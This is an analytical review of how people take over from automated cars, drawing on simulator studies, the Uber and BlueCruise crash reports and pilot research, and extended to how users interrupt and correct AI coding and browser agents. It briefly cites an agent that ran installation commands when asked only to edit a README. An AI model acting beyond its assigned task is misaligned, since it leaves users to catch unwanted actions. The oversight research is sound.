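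That image can show how urgent the situation is even if the driver doesn't know the distance or speed. A car of width W at distance d fills an angle of about W ÷ d in the driver's view. If the gap closes at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of about W × v ÷ d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives d ÷ v, which is the time to collision. The image of an obstacle 7 seconds away therefore grows by about 14% per second, and the image of one 2 seconds away by about 50%.

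Suppose, as an invented example, that a driver brakes when the tally reaches 10 points:

- In an urgent situation, the tally rises by 5 points per second, and the driver brakes after 2 seconds.
- In a less urgent one, it rises by 2.5 points per second, and the driver brakes after 4 seconds.
- If mental distraction slows the tally by a fifth, these times become 2.5 and 5 seconds.

Real evidence is noisy, so the tally also fluctuates at random. When it rises slowly, these fluctuations have more time to add up, so responses are more variable as well as slower. This fits the findings that drivers take longer to take over when they have more time available, and that takeover times vary more when their mean is higher.

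In some steering models, the driver first makes a practised movement, such as a single pulse of the wheel, and then corrects whatever error remains. This would explain the wobble on the Stanford track, where the practised movement was suddenly far too large.

Researchers could test whether late starts explain bad takeovers by delaying the response in a model of manual emergency driving and comparing the result with real takeovers. If real drivers brake harder than the delayed model predicts, a late start can't be the full explanation. One model by Markkula and colleagues has reproduced the broad pattern in Gold's experiment, where drivers with less time braked more. But as of McDonald and colleagues' 2019 review, no one had thoroughly validated a model of the whole takeover.

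### Eighteen failed takeovers

Gruden and Jakus (2023), in *Prevzem vodenja pogojno avtomatiziranega vozila*, watched recordings of every failed takeover in a simulator study, because averages show little about what a failure looks like. The 36 participants played Tetris on a phone while the car drove through thick fog at 110 km/h. Each had to take over six times, with 6 seconds' warning before an obstacle.

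In 144 of the 216 takeovers, one lane was still open and nobody crashed. In the other 72, the whole road was blocked and the driver had to stop. Drivers crashed in 18 of these, or a quarter.

Gruden and Jakus sorted the crashes by their most likely cause:

- In eight, the driver never braked before the collision. Most of these drivers took over by steering, and some even left the road to get around the obstacle.
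- In five, the driver acted too late to stop. This group includes drivers who touched the brake or wheel quickly but then did nothing more.
- In two, the driver never took over, and the car hit the obstacle at full speed.
- In two, the driver took over but kept playing the game.
- In one, the driver took over in time, then switched the automation back on before dealing with the obstacle.

Six seconds was enough to stop, though without much to spare. At 110 km/h, the obstacle was about 183 metres away when the request came. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 58 metres to stop, so the driver had about 4 seconds to start braking. With gentler braking at 5 m/s², the driver had about 3 seconds.

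Several of the drivers who crashed would have had good takeover times, because the measured time ends at even a light touch on the brake, whether or not the driver then goes back to playing Tetris. Gruden and Jakus argue that a car should not treat a single input like this as a complete takeover. It could give the driver the steering but keep control of speed, and slow down until the driver has clearly taken over. An AI agent's user might likewise click "Take over task" and still leave the booking unfinished, so the click is a poor measure of whether the takeover succeeded.

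The high share of drivers who steered without braking may partly reflect the experiment. Steering into an open lane would work in two out of three cases, and drivers may have come to expect an open lane. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement of what they saw on video. Still, the failures show that drivers can crash for reasons other than a slow response. These drivers needed to choose the right action and carry it out.

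### Whether awareness predicts quality

If drivers choose badly because they don't know what is around them, those with better situation awareness should drive better. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, with 466 takeovers by 57 drivers and the same set-up as the Delft experiment on adaptive time budgets.

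The researchers compared awareness with spare capacity, which is a driver's ability to handle a task minus the demands of that task. Drivers rated both after each takeover, and eye tracking supplied further measures. The researchers first trained a machine-learning model to predict each driver's performance from characteristics such as age, experience and driving style. They then added awareness or spare capacity to the model and measured how much its typical error fell.

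| What the model predicted | Error reduction with awareness | Error reduction with spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | 9.2% | 2.8%, not significant |
| Time to look at the road | 9.7% | 1.2%, not significant |
| Takeover time | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Minimum time to collision | None | 3.0%, not significant |
| Largest steering angle | 3.4%, not significant | 10.0% |
| Peak acceleration | 0.7%, not significant | 13.9% |
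| Peak braking | 2.6%, not significant | 13.1% |

Awareness helped predict how quickly drivers looked up and pressed the button, but not how well they then drove. Drivers with less spare capacity steered, accelerated and braked more sharply. Neither measure helped predict how close drivers came to a collision.

Knowing about the traffic may still matter. The researchers relied on ratings and eye movements rather than asking drivers where the other cars were, as in a freeze probe. They also counted several measures of mirror use as signs of spare capacity, although other researchers treat looking in mirrors as a sign of awareness. Some of what drivers knew about the traffic may therefore have been counted as spare capacity.

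Drivers rated their spare capacity after the takeover, and someone who has just braked hard may well call the task difficult for that reason. It is safest to conclude only that drivers who feel overloaded tend to drive abruptly, without assuming which causes the other. Even the better predictions left most of the error in place, so neither measure would let a car reliably identify a driver who is about to take over badly.

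### What people forget when a machine does the work

The problems so far come from being away from the controls for minutes. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens to people who are away from them for much longer. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators watched automatic systems and took over when the automation failed.

Bainbridge's central irony is that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts the designers could not automate. The operator has to monitor the machine and take over in an emergency, but automation removes the routine practice that would prepare the operator for the hardest part of the job.

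She argued that this affects physical and mental skills in different ways:

- Physical control loses its refinement without practice. A skilled operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while an unpractised one overshoots and has to correct.
- Knowledge becomes harder to recall when a person seldom uses it. People also learn what works by trying things and seeing the result, which they cannot do by watching a machine.
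- Understanding of the current situation takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

The last of these is the out-of-the-loop problem, which can affect even a highly practised driver. The other two are losses of skill, which a few seconds of watching the road more carefully would not restore.

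Lost skill matters more in an emergency, because operators usually have to take unusual actions that require more skill than normal work. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She pointed out that the most reliable systems may require the most training, since their operators get the least practice.

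Her argument explains why skill might fade, but not how fast it fades or which skills fade first. The best evidence on that comes from aviation.

### Airline pilots who seldom fly by hand

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew through routine and unusual situations with different amounts of automation. The researchers graded their flying and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

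The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the usual automation, they made more frequent and more serious mistakes when tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments.

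Pilots whose minds had wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep such skills better if they stay actively engaged in supervising the system. But the study tested each pilot at only one stage of a career, so it could not show how much skill any of them had lost. Pilots whose minds wander may also do worse for other reasons.

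Hand-flying skill can also decline with disuse. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. Both studies could be right if pilots keep the basic ability to control an aircraft but lose some precision.

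The pilots' difficulty with mental tasks is the more relevant finding for people who use AI agents. Someone who has let an agent book every trip for a year will still know how to click through a website, but may find it harder to remember which fare rules to check or to notice that a connection is too short. Whether people lose such skills after working with AI has to be tested separately, and the comparison is loose because pilots are trained and regularly checked.

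### How little anyone knows about drivers

There is very little evidence on whether drivers lose skill over months or years of using automation. Most takeover experiments are laboratory sessions lasting a few hours at most, so they can measure how someone drives after ten minutes of playing Tetris but not after a year of hardly touching the wheel on motorways.

In the studies that McDonald and colleagues reviewed, drivers' prior experience with systems such as adaptive cruise control affected how quickly they looked up and how much they improved with repetition, but did not appear to affect how well they controlled the car. This is at most mild reassurance that using automation doesn't erode driving skill, because drivers still steer when using adaptive cruise control.

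By contrast, in a more recent study by Liang and colleagues (2025), drivers who used assistance systems less often tended to keep a longer minimum time to collision. Frequent users may have lost some skill, or less capable drivers may have been more likely to switch the systems on. The study was not designed to tell these explanations apart.

The short clips that Wang and Zhou analysed show how people took over in everyday driving, but they don't show whether those people drove better before they had the system.

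A convincing study would test people's manual driving before they get an automated car, test them again after a year or two, and compare them with similar people who kept driving themselves. Researchers would probably have to start with Level 2 cars, because so few private owners have Level 3. Drivers may lose less skill than one might fear, since most still drive by hand in towns and car parks. But that practice may not maintain the skills needed for an emergency at 120 km/h, and people who learn to drive in automated cars may never acquire them.

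## When the automation fails without asking for help

In most takeover experiments, the car tells the driver when to act. In a silent failure it doesn't. A car that has not recognised the cones in its lane drives towards them as smoothly as it drives along an empty road, and the driver has to do three things without a prompt:

- Notice the hazard. A driver who is looking at a phone fails here, and so may one who is watching a dark road or following a van that blocks the view.
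- Judge that the car will not deal with it. Seeing the cones is not enough, because a car that has recognised them also keeps driving towards them for a while before it brakes. A driver who expects it to brake will wait.
- Act in whatever time is left. A driver whose hands are in their lap, or who is unsure whether to interfere, may lose another second.

A driver who gets a takeover request doesn't have to judge whether to take over and has much less to notice unaided. Takeover times from experiments with requests are therefore a poor guide to how quickly drivers respond to silent failures.

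### The operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental system meant to drive it along mapped routes. An operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and intervene in an emergency, much as a driver using Level 2 automation does. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds. It is a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

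| Time before impact | Uber's system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down at the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 s | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency and holds back from braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
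| About 1 s | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Switches off | Starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms, and it relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it, so the failure was effectively silent.

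The operator failed at the first step. According to phone records, she was streaming a television show. She looked down 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but it recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

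The board named her distraction as the probable cause and listed several contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. It rarely reviewed the video of its operators and lacked adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less because it has worked well. The board traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the Arizona Department of Transportation's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian, who had taken drugs and was crossing away from a crosswalk.

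Uber had also removed a technical safeguard by switching off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. That experience gives a person good reason to expect another uneventful trip, so the board treated her inattention as a risk Uber should have planned for.

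### One second in five

Owners of Level 2 cars get less training than Uber's operators did, but their cars may monitor them more closely. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) shows how this monitoring can fail. It covers two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

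In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford was travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h). Its driver had a clear view of the lane for about 12 seconds before reaching the stopped car, but he was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. In the last five seconds he alternated between the screen and the road, looking at each three times, for up to 1.6 seconds at the screen and up to 0.4 seconds at the road. He watched the road for only one second in total, but the monitoring system rated him as attentive.

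It did so because its timer triggers an alert when the driver has looked away for 5 seconds without a break, and a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the count. In principle, a driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and back for 0.2 would watch the road about 4% of the time and never get an alert from BlueCruise. The San Antonio driver did get two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and went back to the screen after both.

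The other driver, in Philadelphia, had been drinking, was probably using a phone and was driving 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Investigators tested the monitoring system and found that it could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held up in front of it.

The NTSB found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. It recommended that Ford's monitoring add up short distractions over a longer period, and that US regulators require effective driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars.

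Ford pointed out that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN story carried by KVIA. That is compatible with the board's criticism, because a system can work as intended and still surprise its driver. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, since false detections could make it brake for a bridge or a sign. The owner's manual does not specifically mention this, so a driver who saw a stopped car ahead could easily expect the Ford to brake for it.

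### Drivers who watched and still crashed

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when the driver is watching the road. The 106 participants, all Volvo employees who did not work on automation, rode in a Volvo XC90 on a test track. The car followed another at up to 70 km/h and steered, braked and kept its distance almost perfectly.

After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane, about 3 seconds away. The object had been briefly visible in a bend, 14 seconds before the drivers reached it. The test car braked by itself in the first of three experiments but did nothing in the other two, so the drivers had to brake or steer.

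| Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Short: supervise the car | None | One driver steered before the car braked |
| 16 | Two-page manual on the driver's role and the car's limits | To watch the road | 5 hit the object |
| 30 | Half-hour class with videos of such failures | To watch the road | 7 hit the object |
| 30 | The same class | To watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 hit the object |

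The reminders worked as intended. Without them, more than a third of the drivers looked away for over 8 seconds, and one was asleep when the object appeared. In the second experiment, which added reminders and a manual, nobody looked away for 8 seconds. But 21 of the 76 drivers who had to act (28%) still crashed. Keeping their hands on the wheel did not help, and neither did having learned in a class that the car might not detect objects on the road.

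In Victor and colleagues' explanation, drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it. The explanation draws on a theory in *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and works to reduce its prediction errors. A driver who expects the car to brake isn't surprised by an approaching obstacle until the car fails to brake, and by then there is little time left.

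A rough calculation shows how little time the driver has. At 70 km/h, an obstacle 3 seconds away is 58 metres ahead, and a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 24 metres to stop. A driver who decides to brake as soon as the obstacle appears has about 1.8 seconds to get a foot on the pedal, and waiting a second to see whether the car will brake reduces that to about 0.8 seconds.

Many of the drivers' own accounts fit this explanation. Of the 16 who crashed after the class, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One recalled thinking at first that the car "might handle this". On average, drivers who crashed rated their trust that the car would handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object. These ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because drivers gave them afterwards, and someone who has just swerved around the object is unlikely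 to report having trusted the car to avoid it.

Inattention also played a larger part than the paper's emphasis on expectation suggests. In the last five seconds, 38% of the drivers who crashed after the class glanced away at least once, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. Some drivers may also have let the car hit a rubbish bag because they were on a test track with a safety driver on board and expected no serious consequences, as a few of them said.

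The study had no group driving manually, so it can't show how many people would have hit the object without automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports a simulator experiment that compared the two. Drivers started their first relevant manoeuvre later with hands-off Level 2 automation than when driving manually, and came closer to a collision. But they first looked at the hazard at significantly different times in only one event, and the researchers suspect that difference was due to chance. These results are consistent with automation delaying the decision to act more than it delays seeing the hazard.

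### How drivers explain what the car does

A driver can't judge whether the car will cope without some idea of what it can do. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American owners of cars with driver assistance, 12 of whom had Teslas, about behaviour that had surprised them. The owners had formed theories about what their cars could detect. One had watched the car swerve around a deer but drive straight through boxes and potholes. Another had concluded that it would not "avoid anything that does not look like a cone". A third, who had driven across North Dakota and Montana, thought the system stopped working when there was too little other traffic.

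Owners used these theories to decide when to trust the car, and one kept the automation off in crowded tourist areas. But Perry and Ammari found that owners had no way to check whether their theories were right. A driver whose car has swerved for a deer could reasonably expect it to swerve for a rubbish bag too.

Drivers also describe handovers caused by the driver monitoring itself. One driver quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone. The car beeps, the driver said, and then "it'll kick you out". Another found it hard to prove that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching off Tesla's Autopilot.

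If driving automation responds to inattention by switching off, it gives control to a driver who has just failed to supervise it. BlueCruise's response is better in theory, because it slows the car to 10 km/h or a complete stop if the driver ignores its alerts. Sixteen interviews and a few quotations can show what kinds of surprises drivers encounter, but not how often.

### Whether better automation makes worse supervisors

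The argument that reliable automation makes people worse at monitoring it goes back to Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation". The less often a system fails, the less a person gains from watching it and the less they expect to be needed, so they may become complacent. Their vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, may also decline even when they are trying to pay attention. Complacency and lapses of vigilance look alike on a cabin camera, but a tired driver may need a break, while a complacent one needs a reason to believe that the system will fail again.

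Victor and colleagues cite Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis of 18 studies, which found that people who got more help from automation did better at routine work but were less aware of the situation and had more trouble recovering when something went wrong. The meta-analysis concerns how much of the job the automation does, not how often it fails, so it doesn't show whether people supervise less reliable automation better. The test-track study doesn't show this either, because all its drivers used the same highly reliable system. It shows only that many people supervise such a system badly.

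One detail suggests that an occasional failure may not keep drivers alert. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and 6 of the 16 drivers let it. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the rubbish bag. Either they had learned nothing about obstacles from the drift, or they had regained their trust by then.

Even if reliability does make people worse supervisors, the roads may still become safer. What matters is how often the car fails multiplied by how often the driver misses the failure. Here are three invented systems:

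- One fails every 100 hours, and the driver misses 5% of the failures. That makes one missed failure every 2,000 hours.
- One fails every 300 hours, and the driver misses 30%. That makes one every 1,000 hours.
- One fails every 1,000 hours, and the driver also misses 30%. That makes one every 3,300 hours.

In this example, tripling the original system's reliability makes things worse, and only a much larger improvement makes up for the lost attention. The danger is greatest for systems that are good enough to be trusted but still fail fairly often. Nobody has measured the miss rate in ordinary driving well enough to say whether current Level 2 cars are among them.

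### What monitoring and displays can fix

Carmakers can argue that driver monitoring and better displays will offset complacency, and monitoring would do so in part. The test-track reminders kept people's eyes on the road, and a system that added up short glances away from the road, as the NTSB recommends, would probably have detected the San Antonio driver's inattention. But a camera cannot detect whether a driver who is watching the obstacle expects the car to brake.

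A display that shows what the car has detected and what it plans to do might help with that. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a moving simulator. One group saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw a green line showing its planned path, a third saw both, and the last saw neither. Each driver faced six silent failures, in situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. In that case, the display's warning was a missing box around the pedestrian or a green line running straight through them.

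Drivers took over in about 85% of the events analysed. After each event they rated their own awareness of the situation, and those who reported more awareness were more likely to have taken over. Wang and colleagues then used a path analysis to split each display's effect on takeover success into an indirect part, which comes through awareness, and a direct part, which is the rest. The indirect part is the display's effect on awareness multiplied by awareness's effect on takeover success (0.512). For the boxes, that gives 0.840 × 0.512 = 0.43. These numbers are in the units of the statistical model, not percentage points.

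| Display, compared with none | Effect on awareness | Indirect effect on takeover success | Direct effect on takeover success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes around detected objects | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.01, not significant |
| Planned path | 0.64 | 0.33 | −0.34, not significant |
| Both | 0.41 | 0.21 | −0.02, not significant |

All three indirect effects are statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that the displays helped drivers take over mainly by making them more aware. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests because the direct effects are very uncertain. For the boxes, the true direct effect could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.68 and 0.70, enough to cancel the benefit or more than double it. For the planned path, the direct and indirect estimates cancel out. Taking over successfully may also have made drivers feel more aware in hindsight.

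Drivers who saw only the boxes reported more awareness than those who saw both the boxes and the planned path, perhaps because the fuller display was cluttered. The two displays that included the path also raised trust in the car, by about 16 and 21 points against an overall average of 46. The added trust is a concern because the car kept failing in this experiment, and the drivers who crashed on the test track had reported high trust.

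These drivers had also practised a silent failure beforehand and then experienced another every few minutes. An owner who has driven for months without a silent failure may stop checking the boxes. The list of steps a browser agent shows its user has the same weakness as the boxes, because it contains only what the agent has taken into account. To catch a baggage fee that the agent overlooked, the user has to notice that a step is missing.

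A more radical remedy is to stop asking people to supervise. De Winter and colleagues at Delft investigated an arrangement in which the person drives and the automation takes over only when an eye tracker detects that they are distracted. The car does not signal that this backup is ready, so that drivers will not come to rely on it. This design keeps drivers in practice and engaged in the driving, but they lose the relief from steering that draws many people to Level 2.

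## When and why people step in on AI agents

Like a driver, the user of an AI agent may step in because the system requests it or because something looks wrong. Researchers can count both kinds of intervention in session logs, which record the user's prompts, the agent's actions and any interruptions. Developers were the first to use agents on a large scale, so most of the available logs come from coding agents, which read, write and run software for them.

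### How often people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. It divides each session into turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working on a prompt and ends when it finishes, stops to ask a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026.

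New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted about 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also approved fewer actions individually. At the time, Claude Code asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file, but users could switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 used it in more than 40%.

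Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. It reports no new interruption rate, but the typical session had about four turns. If every turn were equally likely to end in an interruption, a user who interrupts 5% of turns would interrupt at least once in about 19% of four-turn sessions, and a user who interrupts 9% of turns would do so in about 31%. The real shares are probably lower, because interruptions are likely to cluster in sessions that go badly.

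Data from outside the company show a similar rate. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories, up to September 2026. In the Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the data, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns.

Users were ten times as likely to let the agent finish and then object as to interrupt it. After about 46% of turns, the user's next prompt corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. The figure is approximate because a language model sorted the prompts, but it shows that interruptions are a small part of how people correct agents. Drivers, by contrast, can rarely wait until a manoeuvre is over.

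These developers all chose to install a tool that publishes their session logs, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own repository. They are early adopters, and people working on private company code may behave differently.

### Why people step in

Anthropic had its Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent cause. The five most common were:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
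|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to do the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| The requirements had changed | 5% |

In about half of the interruptions, the user was correcting the agent or giving it information, or thought it was slow or doing too much. In at least 19%, the user had got what they needed, wanted to do the next part themselves or had changed their mind. Interruptions are therefore a poor measure of an agent's failures. Many of the Level 2 drivers in Wang and Zhou's recordings also took over only to turn or change lanes.

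Baumann and colleagues describe a session in which a developer stepped in to correct an agent. The developer had asked it to update a project's README, a file of introductory notes, but it began running installation commands. The developer stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

Users also tend to interrupt when the agent moves from planning to doing. Claude Code's command for leaving planning mode accounts for about 0.1% of tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. The agent has finished its plan by then but has not yet changed any code, so redirecting it wastes little work. It is also a natural pause, so some of these interruptions are closer to answering a request than to taking control unprompted.

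The main evidence on browser tasks comes from *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026). Twenty people aged 20 to 30 each completed 20 web tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and chose the other ten themselves. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and users could let it continue, pause it or take over. The resulting dataset of 400 tasks is called CowCorpus.

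Participants gave three kinds of reason for stepping in:

- The agent made a mistake. It clicked the wrong thing, acted too early or repeated the same useless step.
- The agent's choice did not match the user's preference. Sometimes it ignored a stated limit, such as shoes under $100. In other cases the user had never stated the preference, and realised only on seeing the agent's choice that they wanted a particular brand of toothpaste.
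- The website was too difficult for the agent. Users dealt with drop-down menus and with captchas, the puzzles that sites use to keep out bots. Some also took over as a precaution when a mistake would be hard to undo, especially if the agent had already failed at the task.

Guo and colleagues do not report how common each reason was. The toothpaste case matters because a more capable agent might not prevent it. If users work out what they want by watching the agent choose, some will need to step in no matter how well it follows instructions.

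### Keeping control or handing it back

After stepping in, a user can return the task to the agent or finish it alone. Guo and colleagues measure this with a handback rate. They treat an unbroken run of actions by the user as one intervention and count a handback if the agent takes at least one action afterwards:

handback rate = interventions followed by an agent action ÷ all interventions by that user

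Suppose a user steps in four times over several tasks. Three times they fix a search filter and the agent carries on. The fourth time they complete the search themselves. Their handback rate is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%.

The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort the 20 participants into four groups based on this rate, how often they stepped in, how late in the task they did so, and how much of the work they did.

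| Style | How often they stepped in | When | Handback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | – | – |
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Low |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Medium |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | High |

The styles are a convenient description, but 20 people are too few to establish that users come in four types. Guo and colleagues set the number of groups, so the algorithm would have produced four groups from almost any data.

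A low handback rate is also ambiguous. A user who makes only the last click of a task has nothing left to hand back, but the formula counts this the same as giving up on the agent halfway. The takeover group stepped in late, so timing may explain part of its low rate. A high rate doesn't show that the handback went well either, because a single further action by the agent counts as a handback.

On the shared tasks, users performed an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps and were in control for 24 of the 117 seconds. On their own tasks, they performed 0.9 of 7 steps. However, the paper also reports 1,476 human actions in total, about three times what these averages imply, so it is uncertain how much work users did. Users could attempt a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit, so some of the worst attempts may be missing.

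### Whether agents ask at the right moment

Users could skip much of this monitoring if an agent asked for help whenever it needed it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), and less often to request missing passwords or access (12%) or to get approval for an action (11%).

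Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found that users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification, which it did in only about 3% of turns. Different counting methods may explain part of the disagreement. Baumann and colleagues appear to count the use of one tool for asking users structured questions, which would leave out a question at the end of an ordinary reply.

Asking more often would not help much if the agent asked at the wrong moments, and the right moments are hard to predict. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user was about to step in, based on the screen and the previous actions. Users stepped in at 37 of the 251 steps in the test data. The best model identified 8 of those 37 and raised 8 false alarms. It was right at 85% of steps overall, the same as if it had always predicted that the user would not step in.

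Even so, users liked an agent that paused only when such a model predicted they would step in. Sixteen people rated it 37% higher on average than the original participants had rated the ordinary version. Only four of the sixteen had tried both versions, and the assignment to versions wasn't random, so the size of the improvement is doubtful.

### Why experienced users interrupt more

People who trust Claude Code enough to stop approving its actions also interrupt it more. Anthropic suggests that they have changed how they supervise. New users check each action beforehand and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also sees the higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring.

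If experienced users interrupt an agent more often than new users do, they may be watching more closely or may be better at recognising trouble. But they may also be no more watchful and just be correcting mistakes later. They would then interrupt the agent over a mistake that a new user would have blocked by refusing permission.

A rough calculation shows whether the move to auto-approval could explain the increase by itself. Suppose refusals don't count as interruptions, and users interrupt a fixed share of turns with step-by-step approval (s) and another fixed share with auto-approval (a). Treating the shares of sessions as shares of turns gives two equations:

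- New users: 0.8s + 0.2a = 5%
- Experienced users: 0.6s + 0.4a = 9%

The solution is s = 1% and a = 21%, which means users would have to interrupt auto-approved turns about 21 times as often as the others. That is hard to believe when the overall rate in Baumann's data is 4.5%, so something else has probably changed too.

Longer turns are a plausible explanation for the increase in interruptions. In Anthropic's later study, each prompt set off about 5 actions in a typical novice session and 12 in a typical expert one. If users had a 1% chance of interrupting at each action, they would interrupt about 5% of the short turns and 11% of the long ones without watching any more closely. "Expert" here means someone who knows the subject of the task well, not someone who has used Claude Code for a long time, so the figures don't directly apply to experienced users. But they show that longer turns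 could produce an increase as large as the one Anthropic observed. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

In Baumann and colleagues' data, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in the most recent months. The interruption rate stayed stable over that period, but it should have risen if delegating more work always led to more interruptions. The users in the dataset also changed over those months, so these figures are weak evidence of how any one person changes with experience.

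The evidence that users monitor more closely is therefore weak. A better test would count interruptions per action and measure how soon each one followed a mistake. Users who watch closely would stop the agent within a few actions of a mistake, much sooner than users who check occasionally.

Step-by-step approval may not involve much monitoring either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the company calls approval fatigue. The 93% rate alone does not prove fatigue, since most of the actions may have been harmless. But people who approve one harmless action after another have little reason to read the next prompt carefully, much as drivers lose vigilance when the car almost never fails.

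In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would by default replace approval of each action on individual and team plans. In October, it announced that most other Claude apps would follow. The February figures describe people who had to choose auto-approval. New users now get something similar from their first session, so running without approvals is no longer a sign of growing trust.

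Late correction is safe only if the user can undo what the agent has done. Anthropic also examined almost a million individual tool calls by agents that its customers had built on Claude. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of tasks containing such an action must be larger. If irreversible actions were spread at random, a task of 40 tool calls would have about a 27% chance of including at least one, though they probably cluster in certain kinds of task.

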